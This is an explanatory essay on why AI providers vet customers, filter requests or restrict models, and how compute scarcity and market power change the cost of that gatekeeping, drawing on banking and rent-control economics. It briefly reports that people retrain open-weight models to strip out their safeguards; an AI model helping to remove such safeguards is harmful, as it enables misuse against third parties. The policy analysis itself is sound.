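# Scarcity, market power and voluntary safety gatekeeping by AI providers

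## What is voluntary safety gatekeeping, and what is claimed about scarcity?

Voluntary safety gatekeeping is an AI provider's choice to vet customers, refuse some uses of a model or limit a model to selected users in order to prevent harm to others, when no law or government order requires it. The practice is older than the market for language models. In 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory with nothing to sell, released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version. OpenAI (2024) later told a US government agency that it did this because it could not tell whether people would use the model for things like phishing emails.

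Gatekeeping is harder to explain once a provider has paying customers, because it means turning down money for a service the provider could perform, and perhaps losing the customer to a competitor. One explanation is that the provider loses little by declining, because it has more customers than it can serve or so few rivals that most customers will stay anyway. If that is the only reason, the safeguards will last only as long as the shortage or the lack of rivals.

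Gatekeeping is "voluntary" if no law requires it at the time, whatever the company's motive. A company that vets customers because it fears future regulation or bad press still does so voluntarily. By contrast, Anthropic did not act voluntarily when it switched off two of its Claude models in June 2026, because it was complying with a US export-control directive. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British security think tank RUSI, recounts the episode.

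### Vetting, refusing, restricting

A provider can vet its customers. OpenAI did this with its first commercial product, an API released in June 2020 that let customers' software use a model kept on OpenAI's computers. It admitted only approved customers and reviewed each proposed application before it went live, asking how open-ended and risky the application was and who would use it (OpenAI 2020).

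Other safeguards apply to the request, whoever makes it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public in June 2026 with safety classifiers, which are separate models that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. When a request seems to concern hacking, or biology and chemistry, the user still gets an answer, but from a fallback, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions and admitted that it had tuned the classifiers to be stricter than ideal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered the fallback in launch week, which is an example of a false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard blocks or diverts.

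A provider can also withhold the model itself from most customers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, eleven outside launch partners and over 40 other organisations received access for defensive work.

In practice, providers combine these. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the versions on sale in late 2026, are the same underlying model. The public gets it with the filters on, while security teams and life scientists can apply for fewer restrictions through the verification programmes that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes. Such programmes are usually called trusted access, and RUSI notes that OpenAI set one up for cybersecurity work with GPT-5.5.

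The cost to the seller varies widely by method. A provider that restricts a model gives up most of that model's market, and vetting slows every sale, even to honest customers. A filter with a fallback affects few requests and usually keeps the customer, so a provider could keep using one long after vetting or restriction had become too expensive.

### Why an API makes this possible

All of this is far easier while the model stays on the provider's machines. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes software as information, which people can copy and alter, from software as a tool, which they can use without having a copy and only in the ways the provider allows. Because API users have to log in, the provider can check who they are, monitor and cap their requests, change the rules later and close their accounts. OpenAI and Microsoft disrupted several state-linked hacking groups that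 were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI argued that they could not have done this if the groups had been running their own copies.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Anyone with a copy can delete the filters that came with it and retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model once it is released. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in 2025 after outsiders found it sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm, but cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

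A developer of open weights can gatekeep only before release, by declining to publish, publishing in stages, or leaving dangerous material out of the training data. This limit also matters to API providers, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that major open-weight releases had narrowed the gap to the leading closed models since January 2025. Better open models make displacement more likely, meaning that a refused customer gets the same help from another supplier.

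### Safety gatekeeping and commercial gatekeeping

Providers also refuse customers for reasons unrelated to harm to others. In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access under a clause against building competing products. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what providers disclose about models already in use, cites the case and finds that six of nine developers either have such a clause or ban benchmarking outright.

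Providers also limit access because some use is unprofitable. The day Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its classifiers, it announced that it would remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks, charge for it by use, and return it to the plans when capacity allowed. The classifiers and the subscription change both limited access to the model, but only the classifiers were safety gatekeeping. A fair way to tell such rules apart is by whom they turn away. Rationing restricts customers who pay little for the computing they use, regardless of what they ask for, while a safety rule blocks dangerous requests however much the customer pays.

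That test fails when one rule serves both safety and commercial purposes. The standard example is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Fable 5's classifiers also divert requests that look like part of a distillation campaign. Anthropic's stated reason is that the resulting copies could reach the public without safeguards, but it could also have a commercial reason. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an April 2026 essay in a newsletter on the technology business, points out that cheap copies reduce the leading laboratories' margins and raise the price of the computing they need.

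Fable 5's limits on work towards building rival frontier models caused a sharper dispute. At launch the limits were invisible to users, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After two days of protest, it replaced them with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted the hacking and biology filters but saw these limits as protecting a competitive lead. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* likewise found that several of the company's safety policies conveniently suited its profits, while granting that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety case.

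Releasing a model openly can also serve a commercial purpose. In an October 2022 email that Willison (2026) reproduces, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman proposed releasing an open model of roughly GPT-3's ability, partly to discourage others from releasing similar models and to make it harder for newcomers to raise money. A provider's motive therefore can't be inferred just from whether it releases or withholds a model. A rule that also hampers competitors becomes more valuable to a provider as competition grows, so the survival of a distillation filter in a crowded market would be weak evidence about whether safety rules survive there.

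### What "scarcity" can mean

Capacity scarcity means that customers want more computing than the provider can supply at its posted price. Anthropic was in this position in early 2026, when The Information reported that its products had become less reliable because its servers could not keep up with demand. The opportunity cost of using computing one way is what the provider gives up by not using it another way. For example, Stratechery quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, telling investors that growth at Azure, the company's cloud business, would have exceeded 40% if Microsoft had given Azure's customers all the AI chips it had just brought online, instead of keeping many for its own products and research.

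Market power is the ability to charge well above cost without losing most customers to rivals. It can yield rent, which is profit above what is needed to keep a firm in the market. A firm can choose to spend this rent on safeguards.

A capability lead is the time during which no rival offers a model of comparable ability. It gives market power only over customers who need the extra ability, and a provider can lead at one task and trail at another. In Anthropic's own comparison, Fable 5.2 scored higher than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test (49.1% to 41.1%), but lower on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows (51.4% to 53.9%).

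Capacity scarcity and market power often occur together in AI, but each can exist without the other.

| | Little market power | Strong market power |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity is scarce | Azure: short of AI chips, with other large clouds competing for its customers | Anthropic in spring 2026, as Stratechery describes it: short of computing, with pricing power to protect |
| Capacity is ample | Interchangeable models and enough computing for everyone, so far mostly a forecast | Google Search and Facebook: dominant, and able to serve one more user at almost no cost |

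Azure's place in the table is debatable. Few companies run clouds on that scale, and in an industry-wide shortage even a firm with many rivals can charge far more than its running costs, because its rivals have no spare capacity either. But such a price mostly reflects opportunity cost, since giving one customer an hour on a chip means denying it to another. That markup should disappear when the shortage ends, whereas market power would persist.

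### The claim in two strengths

Stratechery's April essay comes close to the scarcity claim, but its argument concerns one model and the claim is much broader. The essay argued that Anthropic had reasons besides danger for limiting Mythos Preview to a few organisations able to pay a lot: the company lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, and a wide release would have exposed the model to distillation, weakening Anthropic's control over prices. The essay did not dismiss the danger, and it supported giving defenders a head start.

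The strong claim is that voluntary safety gatekeeping ends when there is neither capacity scarcity nor market power. The weak claim is that these conditions make gatekeeping cheaper and therefore more common, but other things may sustain it without them.

The strong form would be refuted if even one provider with spare capacity and close rivals kept turning away substantial revenue for the sake of safety. The revenue has to be substantial because a filter that costs a thousandth of sales could survive in almost any market. Such a provider would be in the bottom left of the table, where frontier AI has offered few examples, so much of the evidence has to come from other industries and from partial changes, such as new capacity or a new rival. The weak form is harder to refute because it concerns tendencies and allows exceptions.

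### Rival explanations and what they predict

Providers usually credit better safeguards when they widen access. When OpenAI (2021) abolished the waiting list for its API, it said progress with safeguards had made this possible. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, gave the same reason for releasing Fable 5. On this view, vetting is a stopgap that providers drop once their filters are good enough.

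Another possibility is that providers set restrictions according to how dangerous a model is. Understanding AI attributes Fable 5's strictness to its hacking ability, which would equal that of Mythos without the filters. Providers can also loosen controls when a model seems less dangerous. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 after it saw no significant misuse of the smaller versions.

Governments and reputation may also drive voluntary gatekeeping. RUSI observes that being a trusted partner of the US government can be worth money to a laboratory, and that some people saw the Mythos announcement as a publicity stunt. *Model access for third parties*, an essay from mid-2026, predicts that the US government will make it steadily harder for laboratories to release their strongest models at all.

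These accounts part ways over what should happen to gatekeeping when market conditions change.

| If the driver is… | Capacity grows | A rival catches up | Prices fall towards cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity or market power (strong form) | Ends, unless market power remains | Ends, unless capacity is still short | Ends |
| Scarcity or market power (weak form) | Loosens somewhat | Loosens somewhat | Costliest safeguards go first |
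| Quality of safeguards | No change until filters improve | No change until filters improve | No change until filters improve |
| Danger of the model | No change, or tightens if the new computing yields a more dangerous model | No change, or loosens if the rival gives the same help freely | No change, or tightens as misuse becomes affordable |
| Governments or reputation | No change while the pressure lasts | Depends on whether the rival faces the same pressure | No change while the pressure lasts |

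If a provider relaxes its safety rules when a rival arrives, the timing is weaker evidence of its motives than it seems. Anthropic describes the risk from its models as help that attackers could not have got from other sources. By that standard, an equally capable model without safeguards removes much of the reason to refuse, so even a conscientious provider might relax its rules at the same time as a cynical one.

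Growth in capacity is a cleaner test, because having more chips gives a provider no safety reason to loosen its restrictions. But chips and filters tend to improve in the same months, and a release that follows both could be explained by either. The specific restrictions that the provider loosened can then help separate the two explanations. If quotas and waiting lists disappear while the model still refuses hacking requests, the shortage explains the quotas but not the refusals.

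Falling prices are relevant to this question only when rivals force them. A provider that has found a cheaper way to run its model can cut the list price and keep its margin, and in that case even the strong claim gives no reason to expect looser safeguards.

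## Why would excess demand make it cheap to refuse a customer?

If a provider already sells everything it can produce and turns a customer away, another customer who is waiting takes the capacity. The provider loses only the difference between what the refused customer would have paid and what the new one pays, which is zero if everyone pays the same posted price.

Excess demand makes it cheap to refuse a customer only if the price is lower than the market would bear. If the provider charged more, enough waiting customers could give up that the queue would vanish, leaving nobody to replace the customer it refused. A shortage of computing capacity therefore explains cheap refusals only if the provider also has some reason not to raise its price.

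### The arithmetic of a refusal

A subtraction gives the cost:

> cost of refusal = margin on the refused customer − margin earned on the freed capacity

Margin here means price minus running cost, which is mostly electricity. It excludes the cost of the chips, because the provider has already bought or leased them and pays for them whether or not it serves the customer.

Suppose a provider has 100 GPU-hours to sell each day (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). It charges $10 for each, and each costs $2 to run. Customers it considers risky buy 5 of the 100. If nobody else is waiting and the provider refuses them, 5 hours go unsold and it loses 5 × $8 = $40, or 5% of its daily margin. If other customers are waiting to buy at $10, they take the 5 hours and the provider loses nothing.

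If the risky customers would pay $15 and the provider could charge them that much, refusing them would lose the provider $25 a day even with a queue, and $65 without one. A short queue also gives only partial protection, as the last row shows.

| Situation | Margin given up | Margin on the freed hours | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No queue | $40 | $0 | $40 |
| Queue at the same price | $40 | $40 | $0 |
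| Queue, but the risky customers would pay $15 | $65 | $40 | $25 |
| Queue for only 3 of the 5 hours | $40 | $24 | $16 |

When other customers take all the freed hours, the running cost cancels out, so the provider's loss from refusing a customer depends only on the price that customer would have paid and the price the others pay. Stratechery points out that AI chips cost so much more than the electricity they use that their owner will run them regardless and only has to decide what to run on them.

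A provider that refuses a customer can use the freed hours even when no other customers are waiting, if its own researchers want more chips. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, said in a spring 2026 Scientific American interview, *What is the AI compute crunch*, that recent reports put research and development at something like 60% of AI companies' computing. But the provider can only guess what that research will return through future models, and its finance department may not count that return as equal to cash.

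A refusal can even save the provider money on flat-rate subscriptions. Heim points out that a subscriber who uses a model ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much but pays the same monthly fee. Refusing one of that subscriber's requests frees capacity and loses no revenue unless they cancel.

The example understates the cost of refusing a customer in two ways. It counts only today's margin, but a customer who is turned away may settle with a rival for years. It also leaves out the cost of vetting, which excess demand doesn't reduce, because a reviewer's hour costs the same however long the queue is.

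If a provider with a queue wrongly classes a harmless customer as risky and refuses them, it also loses little revenue, because the next customer takes their place. The provider therefore has little financial reason to vet accurately, even though its mistakes hurt harmless customers.

### Why would a seller leave the queue standing?

Alchian and Kessel (1962) gave the classic economic account of sellers and employers who choose people on grounds other than money, in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*. They assumed that people in business want things besides money, such as congenial colleagues, prestige and a quiet life, and that they choose more of these when they cost less. In a competitive firm the owners bear the full cost, because whatever the firm spends on such things comes out of profits they could have kept. But once a regulated monopoly, such as an electric utility,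 earns as much as the regulator allows, its owners can't keep any further profit, so indulging their preferences costs them nothing.

Alchian and Kessel wrote mostly about hiring. When a firm pays more than it needs to, more people apply than it has jobs for, and it chooses among them by looks, manners, race or religion. A rejected applicant could normally offer to work for less, but a firm that cannot keep the savings has little reason to accept. They applied the same reasoning to union membership and broadcasting licences, which unions and governments gave out without auctioning them. In a comment printed with the paper, the economist Gary Becker defined the money cost of discriminating against a group as the difference between the cost of dealing with that group and the cost of dealing with an equally productive one. The formula above defines the cost of refusing a customer in the same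 way.

The preferences in the 1962 paper are largely bigotry, whereas a provider that refuses a would-be hacker is trying to protect other people. In both cases, a queue makes it cheap to refuse customers the seller wants to avoid. But a provider that doesn't care about misuse will serve whoever comes next.

No law caps the profits of AI providers, so only parts of this account carry over. Alchian and Kessel thought large unregulated firms such as General Motors would also hold back, because conspicuous profits invite government action. AI companies might have the same worry, but they have offered more ordinary reasons for keeping prices down. Heim said in the spring that they preferred limits on usage to higher prices so that everybody could try the product. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI companies are tightening token limits*, Sam Manning of the research group GovAI said low prices had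 originally served to build market share.

Business reasons like these are a much weaker restraint than a legal cap, because a company can change its mind at any time. If the provider in the example could sell all 100 hours at $14, its $10 price costs it $400 a day. Refusing the risky customers costs nothing extra only because the provider has already given up that $400 for other reasons.

Alchian and Kessel's prediction also fits AI companies awkwardly because they limited it to monopolies that earn the maximum profit they are allowed to keep. They expected a utility that was losing money to watch its costs like any other firm, and AI companies look more like that utility. Fast Company Middle East cites internal figures, obtained by the Wall Street Journal, in which serving models consumed more than half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and both companies also have to pay for research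 and training.

### What landlords and employers did

Rent control is a good place to look for this effect because it holds rents down and usually creates a queue of tenants. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), the political scientist Steven Rhoads argues that a landlord who dislikes Black tenants can turn one away under rent control and be sure that others will want the flat. In an uncontrolled market the flat might stand empty for months, so the same prejudice would cost the landlord rent.

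The theory has limited empirical support. In *Rent Control*, a review of 196 studies for a free-market think tank, Kholodilin (2024) lists discrimination against marginalised groups among the harms that rent control can cause. *Rent Control Does Not Make Housing More Affordable*, from the Manhattan Institute, another think tank opposed to the policy, reports that New York landlords prefer older and childless households. Data on New York renters in *Does Rent Control Reduce Segregation* fit this only partly. Tenants in controlled flats were much older than other renters, but they were also much poorer, which would be odd if landlords were choosing the safest payers from the queue. Their age may not reflect landlords' preferences either, since people tend to stay in cheap flats as they get older.

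Alchian and Kessel tested their theory on 352 Harvard Business School graduates, 36% of whom were Jewish. They predicted that anti-Jewish prejudice would be strongest in industries sheltered from competition, and they counted two groups as sheltered: transport, communications and utilities; and finance, insurance and real estate. Fewer than 18% of the 74 graduates in those industries were Jewish, compared with over 41% of those in other industries. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 times. When they narrowed the finance group to its regulated parts, banking and insurance, 6 of 39 graduates were Jewish.

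The gap is large, but prejudice among sheltered employers is not the only possible cause. Martin Bronfenbrenner, another commentator on the paper, argued that minorities with business experience often respond to exclusion by building up trades of their own. Some of the Jewish graduates may have gone into such trades by choice or through their families. The test also compares industries at only one moment. Following the same employers as their queues of applicants grew or shrank would be closer to what happens when an AI provider adds capacity.

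### Scarce capacity can go to whoever pays most

A shortage forces a provider to choose among its customers, but it can choose by profit and ignore risk. Microsoft kept many of its new AI chips from Azure's customers. Hood said on the January 2026 earnings call that Microsoft's own Copilot assistants came first, then research and product development, and Azure got the remainder. Chief executive Satya Nadella said that while supply was short, Microsoft aimed to build the portfolio with the best lifetime value, meaning the profit a customer brings over the whole relationship. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that executives told Business Insider in July that Copilot still came before Azure customers, even though Microsoft had raised its cloud staff's sales targets by 30%.

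None of these statements mentions danger. They show that a company short of capacity can have a full system for allocating it without considering safety. But they are about dividing chips between product lines, and Microsoft may still consider risk when it approves individual customers.

Rationing by revenue also changes which customers are cheap to refuse. When a provider serves its most valuable customers first, it loses the least money by refusing the least profitable customer it serves, who may be a student or a small charity. Risky customers who pay well are among the first served. A criminal group that expects to extort millions can outbid a school, and so can a legitimate security company that wants capabilities a cautious provider would restrict. For customers like these, the $15 row of the table is more realistic than the row where refusal costs nothing.

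A provider could combine the two methods by first excluding the customers it considers dangerous and then selling to the highest bidders among the rest. But it would lose the difference between what the excluded customers would have paid and what their replacements pay, and that difference is greatest for the customers who most want dangerous help.

### Prices can rise until the queue disappears

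Heim expects prices to ration access eventually, and some companies had begun to raise them by spring 2026. Fast Company Middle East reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu had increased its API prices by 83% since the start of the year and had just announced another 8% increase. OpenAI switched from charging users of Codex, its coding tool, per message to charging by the amount of text processed. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot followed with usage-based billing in June, and Microsoft said on its July earnings call that the change had improved the service's margins through the quarter. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that by autumn the number of Copilot customers using up credits under usage-based billing had grown by more than 75% in three months.

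Suppose the provider in the example raises its price to $14, and customers then want exactly 100 hours, so there is no queue. If the provider refuses the risky customers and leaves their 5 hours unsold, it loses 5 × $12 = $60, which is more than it would have lost at the old price with no queue.

The provider can usually do better than that. Some customers left when the price went up, and a small cut would bring a few of them back. If $13.80 is low enough to sell the last 5 hours, the provider takes in $1,380 a day instead of $1,400, so the refusal costs it $20 a day. A small provider in an industry-wide shortage may not have to cut its price at all, because plenty of its rivals' customers would buy the hours at $14. It then loses nothing, though the refused customer may well buy the hours that one of those customers gave up at a rival.

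Higher prices therefore do not automatically make refusals expensive. The cost of a refusal depends on whether the provider can find another buyer at nearly the same price, and a visible queue is the easiest sign that it can, though not the only one. In a slump with idle machines, buyers are hard to find at any price above running cost, although competition may have pushed margins so low that the provider loses less profit on each lost sale.

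### Filters take capacity away from customers

Vetting a customer uses staff time but hardly any chip time. Safety classifiers run on the same kind of hardware as the model they monitor, so during a shortage they use chip time the provider could have sold.

The extra computing that such filters need can vary a lot. In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that the first version of the company's Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to serve the model. In January 2026 they reported about 1% for a redesigned version. Most of the saving comes from running a check that needs little computing on the model's internal activity during every exchange, and using a larger classifier only when that check finds something suspicious.

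In the example, an overhead of 23.7% would mean that 100 hours of chip time yield only about 81 hours of sales. With customers waiting to pay $10 an hour, the provider would give up roughly $190 a day. A provider with spare capacity and 80 hours of demand could run the same filter in about 19 otherwise idle hours, for $38 in electricity. The shortage makes the filter five times as expensive. At an overhead of 1%, the filter would cost about $10 a day in a shortage and less than $2 with spare capacity.

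Excess demand therefore makes it cheap for a provider to reject whole customers and expensive to examine each request closely. A harmless customer with an unusual question would want the opposite. With the newer classifiers, the difference in cost is too small to influence a provider much, but it could matter again for heavier checks, such as having a second large model read everything an AI agent does over several hours.

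### How short was computing in late 2026?

Companies that sell computing capacity said that it was very scarce and would remain so for at least another year. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon raised its planned investment for the year to $220 billion in July 2026, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said even this would not meet demand in 2026 or, he believed, in 2027. In October, Jassy said that Amazon's cloud business had sold all its capacity for 2026, most of it for 2027 and a good chunk for 2028, apart from a share it always keeps for customers who buy without a long contract (The Information, *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*).

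Cloud companies benefit when customers believe in a shortage and sign early, so their statements need some outside support. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) provides some from practitioners who had trouble getting even ordinary servers from Amazon on demand and who described similar limits at other providers. Microsoft's results also suggest a shortage. Azure's revenue grew by 43% in the quarter to June, and the company said it quickly sold the extra capacity that became available in those months.

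That last detail matters for the formula because it means a provider can quickly sell the capacity it frees. Even an AI company with no queue of its own may benefit, since it could rent out its spare chips. *Cut Off*, Leicht's spring 2026 essay on who will get access to advanced AI, mentions that Anthropic was seeking capacity in less busy data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI. In a market like that, xAI could refuse a risky customer and rent the capacity to a competitor instead.

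Long contracts limit the effect. Hood said in January that many of the chips Microsoft was buying were already under contract to customers for most of the chips' useful lives. A cloud company with a queue can refuse a customer cheaply before it signs such a contract. Afterwards, it would have to break the contract or wait for it to end, however long the queue. Model providers that sell by the month or by the request have more freedom to turn customers away.

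Leicht describes the same mechanism from the buyer's side. Software companies could serve one more country or firm at little cost, so a buyer with money could expect to get the product. He argues that frontier AI is different because each new user takes computing capacity that somebody else wants, so being an "interested buyer" no longer helps much in getting access. He allows that a new market still has some value to a provider, for instance as a foothold for when capacity grows. But in a small market, that value may not justify the cost of complying with local rules and adapting the product.

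Leicht's argument supports the idea that shortages make it cheap to refuse customers, but he does not expect those who lose access to be mainly dangerous. He worries about start-ups, European businesses and governments outside the United States. A provider with more demand than it can serve may turn them away because they are poor, foreign or inconvenient. Leicht treats concern about misuse as a separate reason for providers to restrict their models.

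Leicht and Stratechery differ over how long this will last. Stratechery expects that AI will eventually be good enough for most purposes and computing sufficient to serve everyone, but thinks this is still far off. Leicht doubts that falling costs will help buyers who need the best model, because each new frontier model has cost more to run than the one before. If he is right, the newest models could stay scarce even if capacity grew quickly and older models became plentiful, and providers could keep refusing customers for the newest ones at little cost. His main remedy is to build many more data centres, which would restore some bargaining power to buyers, including those a cautious provider would rather refuse.

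## Does market power make a provider more careful or less?

A provider with idle chips and no queue can still charge far more than its running costs if it has few close rivals. Economists disagree about whether such profits make a company behave better. The profits can pay for safeguards and give the company something to lose, but a high profit on each sale also makes it more expensive to refuse one.

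Suppose competition cuts the price in the GPU-hour example from $10 to $2.50, while running costs stay at $2 and nobody is waiting. Refusing the risky customers, who buy 5 of the 100 hours, now costs the provider $2.50 a day instead of $40. This fall in the cost of refusal is the margin effect. But the provider also needs a vetting team to identify those customers, and the team costs $60 a day whatever the price of computing. The margin on the other 95 hours has to pay for the team, and the rent effect is the fall in that margin from $760 to $47.50 a day, which is less than the team costs.

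| Per day | Price $10 | Price $2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin if the provider serves everyone | $800 | $50 |
| Margin lost by refusing 5 hours | $40 | $2.50 |
| Vetting team | $60 | $60 |
| What remains | $700 | −$12.50 |
| Gatekeeping as a share of the full margin | 12.5% | 125% |

Gatekeeping costs $62.50 a day at the lower price, down from $100, but the provider can no longer afford it. The provider needs a price of about $2.63 to cover the team, and a higher one in practice because the margin must also cover the chips.

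Whether a provider can afford vetting depends on its size as well as the price. If the same team could vet the customers of a provider ten times as large, that provider would earn $475 on 950 hours at the low price and keep $415 after paying the team. A big company in a fiercely competitive market might therefore vet its customers when a small one could not.

However, being able to afford vetting doesn't give a provider a reason to do it. At $10, a provider that cares only about money would save $100 a day by serving everyone. Anyone who expects market power to make companies careful has to explain why those companies would spend their profits on vetting.

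### Future profits as a bond

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler gave one explanation in their 1981 paper *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They asked why a firm would deliver the quality it promised if customers could not check before buying and no court would enforce the promise. A firm that cheats saves money once and then loses its customers. If its price barely covers its costs, those customers were worth nothing to it, so it cheats. A price well above cost changes the calculation, because the firm stays honest as long as

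> one-off gain from cheating < present value of the future profits it would lose

A provider's future profits work like a bond that it forfeits for bad conduct. In the example, $760 a day is about $277,000 a year, which is worth about $2.8 million today at an interest rate of 10%. A margin of $47.50 a day is worth about $173,000. If dropping its safeguards would lose the provider all its customers, an offer of $500,000 to do so would tempt it only if it earned the smaller margin.

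The argument fits AI misuse imperfectly. Klein and Leffler's cheated customers punish the firm by going elsewhere. A hacker who gets help from a model has no reason to leave, and the victims may never have been the provider's customers. The bond therefore works only if somebody else takes the profits away, such as a court, a government or other customers who object and leave. The provider also has to expect to be caught. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, the expected loss at the high price falls from $2.8 million to $280,000, and the $500,000 offer becomes attractive again.

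Economists have studied this question most in banking, where outsiders also bear much of the harm. If a bank takes risks with insured deposits, its owners keep the gains and the insurer covers much of the loss. Michael Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that American banks had long avoided such risks because limits on competition made a banking licence valuable, and a failed bank lost its licence. As competition increased, licences lost value and banks took more risks. Keeley found that large banks with more market power, which he inferred from a high market value relative to the book value of their assets, held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer. But investors may also value a bank highly because it is well run, so the pattern does not prove that market power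 made banks more cautious.

Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz formalised the idea in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000). In their model, a bank gambles if the extra profit it expects now exceeds the chance of failure multiplied by the value of its future business. Competition for depositors raises the interest banks pay, which reduces that value and makes gambling more attractive. Requiring banks to hold more capital puts more of the owners' money at risk, but capital is expensive, so it also reduces the future profits owners want to protect. They therefore favoured combining capital requirements with a ceiling on deposit rates. By the same logic, an expensive safety rule could leave an AI provider with less reason to be careful about risks the rule does not cover.

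John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló objected in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that models like this looked at competition for deposits and ignored competition for borrowers. In their model, loans are expensive when there are few banks, and borrowers respond by choosing riskier projects. More borrowers then default, which makes the banks riskier too, so competition makes banks safer.

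Their point that prices change what customers do also applies to AI. High prices may put off hobbyists before they put off well-funded criminals, so market power could leave a provider with a riskier mix of customers. But low prices make petty fraud affordable. Which effect matters more depends on how much computing the worst kinds of misuse require.

### Does competition punish ethical firms?

The bond argument applies even to owners who care only about money, but Andrei Shleifer, in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), considered owners who also care about ethics. His examples include child labour and bribery. If employing children is cheaper, firms that do so can cut their prices, and their rivals have to follow or lose business. Shleifer treated ethical conduct as something people buy more of as they become richer, so an owner with thin profits buys little. But he thought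 competition also makes societies richer in the long run, and therefore more willing to pay for ethical conduct, so he did not conclude that governments should restrict it.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) found in *The Morality of Markets* that, under fairly general conditions, the intensity of competition does not affect how ethically a supplier behaves. In their model, each supplier chooses a price and a level of ethical conduct, and cares about both profit and harm. They assume that a supplier gives twice as much weight to its conduct when it sells twice as much, which they call consequentialism. They also assume that the extra cost of behaving well is proportional to sales, and that suppliers can change their prices freely.

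A safety filter illustrates the argument. Suppose it costs 10 cents per GPU-hour to run, annoys customers as much as a price rise of 30 cents would, and prevents harm that the provider values at 50 cents. The provider can install the filter and cut its price by 30 cents, so that no customer has a reason to leave. It gives up 40 cents an hour in money for 50 cents' worth of prevented harm. That is a good deal for this provider whether its margin was $8 or 50 cents. In symbols, the provider makes the filter stricter until

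> αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

Here *a* is the strictness of the filter, W′ the harm that a little more strictness prevents, α the weight the provider gives to harm, c′ the extra running cost and φ′ the extra annoyance to customers. No term in the equation depends on the number of rivals or how readily customers switch.

Dewatripont and Tirole explain this as two effects that cancel out. Competition makes customers more likely to leave over an annoying filter, but it also lowers margins, so losing each customer matters less. In a draft of the paper, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) add that a cartel would choose the same conduct as competing firms. Some experimental evidence supports the published argument. Dewatripont and Tirole cite work by Bartling and colleagues in which people playing sellers chose between a clean product and a cheaper, polluting one, and more competition did not reduce their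 concern for those harmed.

The result no longer holds when a supplier cannot cut its price far enough to keep its customers without losing money. If the market price is $2.30, the provider has to charge $2.00 to keep its customers once it installs the filter. Its costs are now $2.10, so it loses 10 cents on every hour. A provider that is more scrupulous than its rivals wants a stricter filter and reaches this point sooner. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when customers prefer laxer suppliers and competition becomes extremely intense, all suppliers, including charities and other non-profits, converge on the conduct of the least ethical for-profit firm. One such firm entering a market of non-profits is enough to cause this. They cite American hospitals, where competition from for-profit hospitals led non-profit ones to put more weight on financial results when they paid and replaced managers.

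The conduct providers converge on need not be terrible, because it still reflects the scruples of the least ethical firm and of workers and investors who accept less money to be associated with a better company. But a market with one reckless provider could be much worse than a market of the same size where every provider is moderately careful. Fixed prices cause a similar problem. For example, a provider that gives a model away cannot make up for an annoying filter by charging less.

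A vetting team also doesn't fit the assumption that ethical conduct costs the same per unit sold. In the draft, Dewatripont and Tirole give a more general formula that divides the supplier's extra cost by its output. In the example, the team costs the small provider 63 cents per hour sold and the provider ten times as large about 6 cents. Splitting a market among many small providers therefore discourages vetting. Fiercer price competition doesn't discourage it as long as the providers stay the same size and none runs out of money.

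Competition makes a provider more careful about customers it already knows are dangerous. Refusing one doesn't annoy other customers, and a lower price cannot compensate the customer who is turned away, so only the margin effect applies. A provider that values the prevented harm at $3 an hour will sell at a margin of $8 an hour but refuse at a margin of 50 cents. The same fall in price can therefore affect filters, vetting teams and individual refusals differently.

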